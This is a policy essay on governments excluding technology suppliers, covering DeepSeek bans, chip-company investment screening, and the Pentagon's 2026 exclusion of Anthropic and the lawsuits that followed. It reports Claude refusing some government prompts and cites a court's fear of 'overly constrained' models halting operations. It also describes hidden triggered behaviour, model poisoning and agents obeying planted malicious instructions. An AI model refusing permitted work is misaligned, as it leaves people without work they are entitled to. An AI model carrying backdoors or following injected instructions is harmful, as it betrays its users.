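The DeepSeek bans were the first prominent case of governments excluding an AI model because of its country of origin. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run them. Its app became popular around the world in January 2025. Within weeks, Taiwan, Australia and several American states had banned it from government devices. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems.

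The Department of Homeland Security extended the exclusion to civilian agencies with an order under section 1323. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes its terms. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, though they can request exceptions. The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not cover national security systems or systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until 20 October. For almost three months, companies selling DeepSeek-based products could not have known from the public record that those products were ineligible. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reported Beijing's reaction.

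*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. The concern about data is strongest for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to servers in China. A copy of the model running on an agency's own computers need not send anything abroad, but it could still contain hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular prompt. Testers cannot rule this out, just as they cannot rule out a kill switch in a chip. There is better evidence of ordinary security weaknesses. In September 2025, testers at NIST reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That is a good reason not to use the model for sensitive work, but the order applies to every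 version, and a later one might do better.

Third-party products derived from DeepSeek are harder to trace than chips. A developer can adapt DeepSeek's weights and sell the result under a new name, or train a different model on DeepSeek's answers without copying any weights. Neither product has a physical part that an inspector could find. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies this as a major difficulty and notes that private use remains legal. Agencies will mostly have to ask vendors how they built their products, and a vendor that bought its model from someone else may not know.

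On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added two other Chinese developers, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and the search company Baidu, to its list of Chinese military companies (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with listed companies since the end of that month. But this restriction does not apply to civilian agencies, and the DeepSeek order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. A civilian agency could therefore replace DeepSeek with Qwen without breaking the order, even though Chinese law gives Beijing similar powers over DeepSeek and Alibaba.

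The government has not decided what to do about private American companies that use Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that officials considered letting companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. They also considered issuing a public warning and putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would stop them from getting American technology without a licence.

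## Screening who may own a chip company

Investment screening lets a government block a new owner of a company or, in some cases, remove an existing one. A purchasing ban only stops the government from buying the company's products. The United States gave its screening legal force after a Japanese bid for a chip company, and some of the hardest cases since then have involved semiconductors.

### Fairchild and the law of 1988

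President Ford set up the investment screening committee, CFIUS, in 1975, but at first it could only study foreign investments. In October 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 per cent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneer of the Californian chip industry, for roughly $200 million. Fairchild was losing money, but it supplied chips for military equipment. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense both opposed the sale, fearing that the United States would come to depend on Japan for advanced chips.

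Fairchild already had a foreign owner. Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services company, had bought it in 1979 without much protest. Opponents in 1986 objected to a buyer from Japan, which was overtaking the United States in memory chips and was in a bitter trade dispute with it.

Officials had no legal test to apply to Fujitsu's proposed purchase of Fairchild from Schlumberger. To block it, the president would probably have had to declare a national emergency, an extreme step against an ally. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 after five months of political pressure, before the government had made any decision it could contest. National Semiconductor, an American company, bought Fairchild later that year for $122 million, about half the value implied by Fujitsu's offer. Fairchild's losses may explain part of the difference, but Schlumberger had also lost its best bidder.

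In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the president block foreign takeovers of American businesses. To block one, the president must have credible evidence that the foreign buyer might use its control of the business to threaten national security, and must find that other laws don't provide adequate protection. Courts cannot review those findings. But in 2014, in a case brought by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a buyer must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president decides.

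### Broadcom and Qualcomm

The best-known use of this power against a chip deal blocked Broadcom's hostile bid of about $117 billion for Qualcomm, a leading developer of mobile phone technology. Broadcom was a chip company run largely from California and legally based in Singapore, not a Chinese buyer. It also nominated six people for Qualcomm's eleven-member board. On 29 January 2018, Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review the bid. On 4 March, two days before shareholders were due to vote, the committee ordered Qualcomm to delay the meeting. President Trump blocked the takeover on 12 March.

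A Treasury official had explained the committee's reasoning in a letter to the companies' lawyers. Broadcom had a reputation for buying companies and cutting their costs. If it cut Qualcomm's research, Qualcomm would have less influence over 5G standards, and Huawei could take its place. Broadcom promised to protect important research and set up a $1.5 billion fund to train American engineers, but this did not change the outcome. Broadcom dropped the bid two days after the president's order.

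Broadcom was about to move its legal home to the United States, which would probably have put the bid beyond CFIUS's reach. It completed the move in April 2018 and bought the American software company CA Technologies that November for about $19 billion. The fear of research cuts may have been reasonable, but screening by nationality is a poor way to protect research, because an American buyer could have made the same cuts without any CFIUS review.

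Congress was already working on a broader reform, which became law in August 2018. Its sponsors worried about Chinese investors who took small stakes in American start-ups and got access to their technology without gaining control. The reform added the rules on minority stakes and mandatory filing, and lengthened the first review from 30 to 45 days.

HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the committee's power to call in a transaction never expires. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip assets it had bought from Emcore for only about $2.9 million in April 2024.

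### Newport Wafer Fab

Britain used a new law to undo the completed takeover of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, one of the country's largest chip factories. The factory was short of money, and Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, already held a minority stake. Nexperia took full control in July 2021 in a deal reported at £63 million.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 came into force in January 2022 and allowed ministers to review deals going back to November 2020. They called in the Newport purchase in May 2022. That November, 16 months after the takeover, they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the Newport company. To make such an order, a minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal has created a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the remedy necessary and proportionate.

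The government gave two reasons, both about what might happen later. The first was that Nexperia might reintroduce compound semiconductors at Newport, which could undermine British capabilities. The factory mostly made ordinary silicon chips at the time, whereas compound semiconductors combine two or more elements and are useful in radar and power equipment. The second was that the site could give Nexperia access to expertise in the surrounding group of Welsh chip companies and make it harder for those companies to work on national security projects.

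Nexperia could ask a court to review whether the order was lawful, but not to reassess the security risk. It announced a challenge, then sold the plant before any court had overturned the order. Vishay, an American manufacturer, agreed in November 2023 to buy it for $177 million (about £144 million) and completed the purchase in March 2024. The price was close to what Nexperia had reportedly paid for the plant plus the £80 million it said it had committed to new equipment, so on these figures Nexperia roughly broke even.

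In 2025 Vishay announced a £250 million investment to make silicon carbide chips, a type of compound semiconductor, at Newport. The government was therefore right about the site's potential, though this doesn't show that Nexperia would have misused the site.

### Nexperia in the Netherlands

Wingtech owned all of Nexperia and had controlled it since 2019, so the Dutch government could not use its investment screening law, which reaches back only to September 2020. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential supplies in an emergency. For up to a year, his order barred Nexperia from moving assets, technology or operations without his permission. He said that serious failings in Nexperia's management threatened the supply of chips and Europe's access to important technology.

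Nexperia's own executives had separately gone to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for disputes over how companies are run. They accused the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of putting his other business interests ahead of Nexperia's. In early October the court suspended Zhang and transferred the shareholder's voting rights to an independent trustee. Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case* reported that the court later upheld these emergency measures. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it. The effect resembled a voting trust at a cleared American contractor, except that Wingtech had not agreed to it.

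The United States had also put pressure on Nexperia. It had added Wingtech to the Entity List, its export blacklist, in December 2024, and the day before the minister's order it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

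China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company makes many of its chips in Germany and Britain, but about 70 per cent went to China for packaging and testing. Most of the chips are simple parts that cost a few cents, and a car can contain hundreds of them. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and European manufacturers warned of stoppages. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November. *Europe's chip crisis* (CMS, 2026) reported in March that carmakers had found ways around the shortage.

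The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures remained in force. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed and ordered an investigation, which the company expected to take several months, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026). Nexperia accuses people in its Chinese units of taking company seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that in November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejected the allegations and said the court-appointed managers were discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2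 billion lawsuit* (2026).

Dutch and Chinese courts are now working against each other. In August, a court in Dongguan, where Nexperia has its main packaging plant, froze 2.14 billion yuan of the company's assets. On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from its Dongguan lawsuit. One demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that violating the order can bring fines of up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China.

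The court also let the managers it appointed look for investors. Wingtech says the managers had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The managers say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. They say the Chinese units have in practice already split off under Wingtech's control, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

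The Dutch government intervened to protect the supply of chips, but the intervention initially led to a shortage. It may still have prevented a larger loss if Zhang was moving Nexperia's technology to China. Intervening after the purchase was harder than at Newport, a single factory on British soil, because most of Nexperia's output passed through a plant that the Dutch authorities couldn't control. A review before Wingtech bought the company would have been much less disruptive.

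### Mandatory notification by sector

Governments now try to catch such purchases early by requiring investors to report them. Under the British act, an investor must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company that does specified work in one of 17 sensitive areas. These areas include AI, computing hardware, satellites and space technology, and cryptographic authentication, which covers products that use encryption to verify a person's or device's identity. The requirement applies to buyers from every country, including Britain. Completing such a deal without approval is a crime, as Reed Smith notes, and the deal has no legal effect.

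The UK government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a fuller review. That review takes up to another 30 working days, and ministers can add 45 more. They can also call in an unnotified deal up to five years after it closes, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*.

The United States receives far fewer filings than Britain, partly because most are voluntary, but it investigates a much larger share of them. The American figures come from CFIUS, and the British figures come from White & Case, Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

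| | United States, 2025 | Britain, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 207 full notices, 140 short declarations | 1,324 notifications |
| Closer review | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 notices | 8 deals |
| Final intervention | 2 presidential decisions | 1 prohibition |

The American count includes some deals more than once. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51, usually because the committee needed more time or the two sides were still negotiating conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, either for commercial reasons or because they could not agree on a remedy. These abandoned deals are easy to miss, but they outnumber the nine presidential decisions of the past ten years.

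CFIUS notices involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components fell from 16 in 2023 to four in 2024, then rose to 17 in 2025. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) calls the rise surging activity, but 2024 looks like the exception.

In its response to public consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government said it would add a separate semiconductor category to its screening list. The category will absorb computing hardware and cover advanced packaging and more chip design work. Some respondents wanted to exempt older technology, but the government refused because chips have so many military and civilian uses. The Nexperia shortage supports that decision, since the parts that car factories had to stop production for were old and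 cheap.

The AI category will narrow to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out those that only use products licensed from others. At present, a company may have to notify because it adapts or tests AI for its own routine business. Respondents also suggested a threshold based on computing power. With new categories for water and critical minerals, the list will grow to 19 areas, according to Pinsent Masons. The current list applies until Parliament receives the new regulations and they take effect.

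The EU has left screening to its member states, and all 27 now have a system. Its revised regulation, which applies from 17 January 2028, sets a common minimum. For the first time, every country will have to require approval before investors can close deals in certain sectors. Barth, Kemp and Coleman list semiconductors, quantum technologies and some AI applications among these sectors. A first review may last no more than 45 days, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). Countries must also be able to review unnotified deals for at least 15 months after completion, and in some cases for up to five years, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland*. By 2025, it would have been too late for the Dutch to review Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia, even with a five-year limit.

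### When the target is an AI company

The number of AI deals that governments review is hard to count. CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI, so a model developer may appear under software publishing or scientific research. In one known case, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, planned to invest in Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips. CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025, after a review that delayed Cerebras's plans to sell shares to the public.

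China has gone further and reversed the purchase of an AI company. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders developed the agent in China, and the company moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

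The commission acted under rules that took effect in 2021 for reviewing foreign investments that may affect national security, and its decision is final under Chinese law. Its one-sentence statement gave no explanation. O'Melveny points out that the statement referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, apparently so that the move to Singapore would make no difference. Officials had another form of pressure because they had kept two of the founders from leaving China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

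Meta cut off Manus's access to its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus said it would operate independently again. Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026) reported that it would delete some users' data as part of the separation.

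An AI acquisition is harder to reverse than the sale of a factory. Nexperia sold the Newport factory to Vishay with its machines and staff. Meta can return shares and close accounts, but its engineers will remember what they learned about how Manus works. A government concerned mainly with technology transfer needs to review an AI deal before the companies start sharing code.

### Whether screening keeps out useful capital

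Critics argue that screening drives away investors whom a country would want, but the British figures give some reason to doubt this. Notifications rose 15 per cent in a year. The government reviewed 1,220 notified deals, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*, and ministers made only nine final orders, fewer than one for every 130 reviews. But these figures leave out investors who never made an offer, just as the approval rate for encryption exports left out products that companies never submitted.

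Delay probably costs ordinary investors more than the risk of refusal does. The British government took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification before the 30-day review period started, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). If a chip company waits two months for £100 million that it could invest at a return of 10 per cent a year, it loses about £1.7 million. By comparison, a 0.7 per cent chance of an order that destroys a fifth of the investment's value amounts to an expected loss of £140,000.

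Waits can be much longer in the United States, where government shutdowns paused the deadlines for active CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total. The Treasury has started a pilot programme that collects information from trusted investors in advance to speed up reviews of their deals. Britain has rejected a fast track for investors from allied countries, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*.

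Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Tougher American reviews contributed, but Beijing was also restricting Chinese investment abroad, and most of the fall came before the 2018 reform took effect. In 2025 Chinese buyers appeared in eight of the 166 reviewed deals for American critical technology companies, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress*. Governments intended much of this deterrence, so it is a drawback only where the investment would have been harmless.

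China's own screening may deter founders as well as investors. After the Manus order, the consultant Duncan Clark said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. But founders could also respond by leaving before they have built anything the government would want to review. It is too soon to tell from investment figures which response is more common.

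There is little evidence that screening at current British rates keeps out much investment from allies. Companies with few possible buyers are most at risk. Newport found an American buyer at a reasonable price, but the sale was not completed until 16 months after the government's order. A start-up running out of money might not survive that long.

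## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American AI developer, under two laws that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had already granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of standard vetting. The dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

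### One term for every AI contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same limit at about the same time.

Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

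In autumn 2025, during talks about a new Pentagon AI platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Under such a term, the law is the only limit on how the military uses a model.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the two restrictions unacceptable.

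Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on the company. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

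### From social media posts to a removal order

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

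Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration removed Claude from a government AI service, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration later issued stop-work orders.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael also emailed Amodei a draft contract and said that the two sides were "very close".

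The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. The California court dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. Either way, the 180 days ended in early September.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

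Hegseth relied on both of the laws that let an agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases. Congress approved the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the 2018 act used to issue the orders against Acronis and DeepSeek. Differences in the two laws' wording mattered in court.

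| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
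| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, with a statement of which purchasing actions the agency may take |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| Urgent cases | No separate rule | The agency may delay notice, but must give it as soon as practicable |
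| Reach over contractors | Suppliers and subcontractors for those systems | Suppliers, and subcontractors on the agency's work |
| Court of review | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 3252 makes up for the lack of notice with other safeguards. The Secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

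The three measures differed in how much of a company's use of Claude they could restrict. A hypothetical software company might use Claude to write code for a Navy targeting system, the Navy's payroll and a chain of private hospitals. Section 3252 affects only the targeting work, because the payroll is not a national security system. Section 4713 can cover both Navy projects. Under Hegseth's post, the company would have had to stop using Claude for all three projects or give up its Navy contracts.

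### The ban on private business

The government conceded in the California case that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that he could not have meant the words literally, because he clearly lacked the authority.

That answer was weak because Hegseth never withdrew the post, and in March the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against this part of it. Law firms were already advising clients to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. Contractors had good reason to take the post literally, since the Pentagon could quietly enforce it by giving the next contract to another firm.

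This demand also went well beyond earlier exclusions. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the Kaspersky ban partly because private customers could still buy the company's software. Even Part B of section 889, the broadest of the Huawei rules, covers equipment that contractors use and does not bar them from all dealings with Huawei.

Trump's order to every agency also went further than section 3252, which gives the Secretary of Defense no power over purchases by other departments. Anthropic argued that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, but the California court rejected the claim because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. The court relied on other grounds to block most of the agencies from carrying out the order.

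### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She issued her final ruling on 27 August, after a hearing that Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

Lin first found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them. Hegseth's post had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the two restrictions had been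 in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led to the same result. Lin answered by citing the government's own filings, in which it said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. On that reasoning, accepting the term would not have removed the risk.

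Second, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. It had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first letting it see and answer the evidence. Lin relied on an 18 August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, was entitled to such a chance. The Pentagon had shown no emergency that would justify acting before hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic could have used the chance to correct a basic mistake in the memo, which assumed that the company could switch Claude off during an operation.

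The evidence on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation was one-sided. Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Each new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. In a court statement of 17 March, Michael warned of interference during an operation, but he dropped the claim a week later. The government's case then rested on the possibility that Anthropic could "poison" a future version.

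Third, Lin found that the Pentagon had broken section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had not told Congress which milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

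Lin set aside the designation and allowed a permanent injunction, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with the company lawfully and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case concerned only the exclusion under section 4713. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion but agreed to decide the case quickly. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this order with the one in which Lin called the government's theory "Orwellian".

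On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to build biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. The majority began its reasoning with this training, which it treated as a way for a supplier to restrict what the military's software will do. It added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and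 causing military operations to fail.

The two courts drew very different conclusions from the same incidents. In one incident, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security work, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

The other was a question an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The majority said the resulting dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin found that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection. The record supports Lin's account of what Anthropic did, but the majority addressed what the Pentagon could safely predict,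 which is a lower standard.

On the constitutional claims, the majority found that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a fair opportunity to respond. It also rejected the First Amendment claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) highlights this distinction.

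Michael's memo partly supports both courts. According to the memo, the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company took the dispute to the press. Lin asked whether the government had proved that Anthropic's insistence on its terms would have been enough on its own. The majority was satisfied that the refusal was the reason.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the petition

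Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sharply criticised the designation at the argument on 19 May, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The judges also asked that day whether the Pentagon could have ended the relationship by less drastic means. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told them the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

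On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says the Pentagon skipped the advance notice Congress required.

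Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. This objection is serious because "manipulate" can mean almost any deliberate influence, but in section 4713 it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often read a general word at the end of such a list in light of the specific ones before it. However, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 instead of copying "an adversary" from the older law, so it probably meant the newer law to reach further.

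The petition was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How both rulings can stand

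The two judgments can both stand because they apply to different government actions. Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and blocked most of the wider measures. She could not review the section 4713 exclusion because Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit jurisdiction over challenges to it. That court upheld the exclusion but did not rule on the president's order or the ban on private business. Neither case concerned the June export order on Anthropic's models.

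The resulting exclusion is narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced but still significant. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies are allowed to use Claude, as are defence contractors on other work. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the same division after the first decisions in the spring.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. A judge could consistently find that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under one law but is a "person" who might manipulate software under the other. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both exclusions came on the same day and rested on largely the same events. If Hegseth signed one to punish speech, it is hard to see why he would have had a different motive for signing the other.

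A higher court may have to settle this. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### A supplier's limits and a buyer's choice

The case for the Pentagon is that an officer planning an operation has to know whether the software will do what is asked, and that the supplier is a poor judge of the operation because it lacks the intelligence behind it. This argument does not require showing that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Michael said in a court statement that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. That arrangement could fail when minutes matter. Ukraine faced a similar problem in 2022, when Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage for an attack on Russia's fleet.

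In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying in a critical military system while reserving control over lawful uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said in April that the military needed "full access" to any model inside its sensitive systems.

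This is a good reason to stop buying Claude but a weaker one to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the company had offered to leave. The military can turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes without using a law against sabotage. If an openly stated contract limit counts as manipulation, an agency could threaten the same label in a dispute with a satellite operator over where its service works, or with a software company over a licence. The supplier would then have to accept the agency's terms or lose both the sale and its reputation.

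The Pentagon's best reply is that declining to buy from Anthropic directly would not remove Claude from products that other companies sell to the military. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with this, and noted that Michael's memo did not mention the problem. But the rule she cited as an example, on subcontracts with debarred companies, exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. The Pentagon could instead have written a ban on Claude into its contracts. That would have been slower, but it would not have required a finding that an American company might sabotage the armed forces.

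The contract term also does not match the risk. An "any lawful use" clause changes what the customer may ask for, but refusals come from how the developer trained the model, so a company could sign the clause and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful order. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that a developer with declared objections is more likely to build them into its product. That is plausible, but the Pentagon had found no sign that Anthropic had ever done so secretly or planned to.

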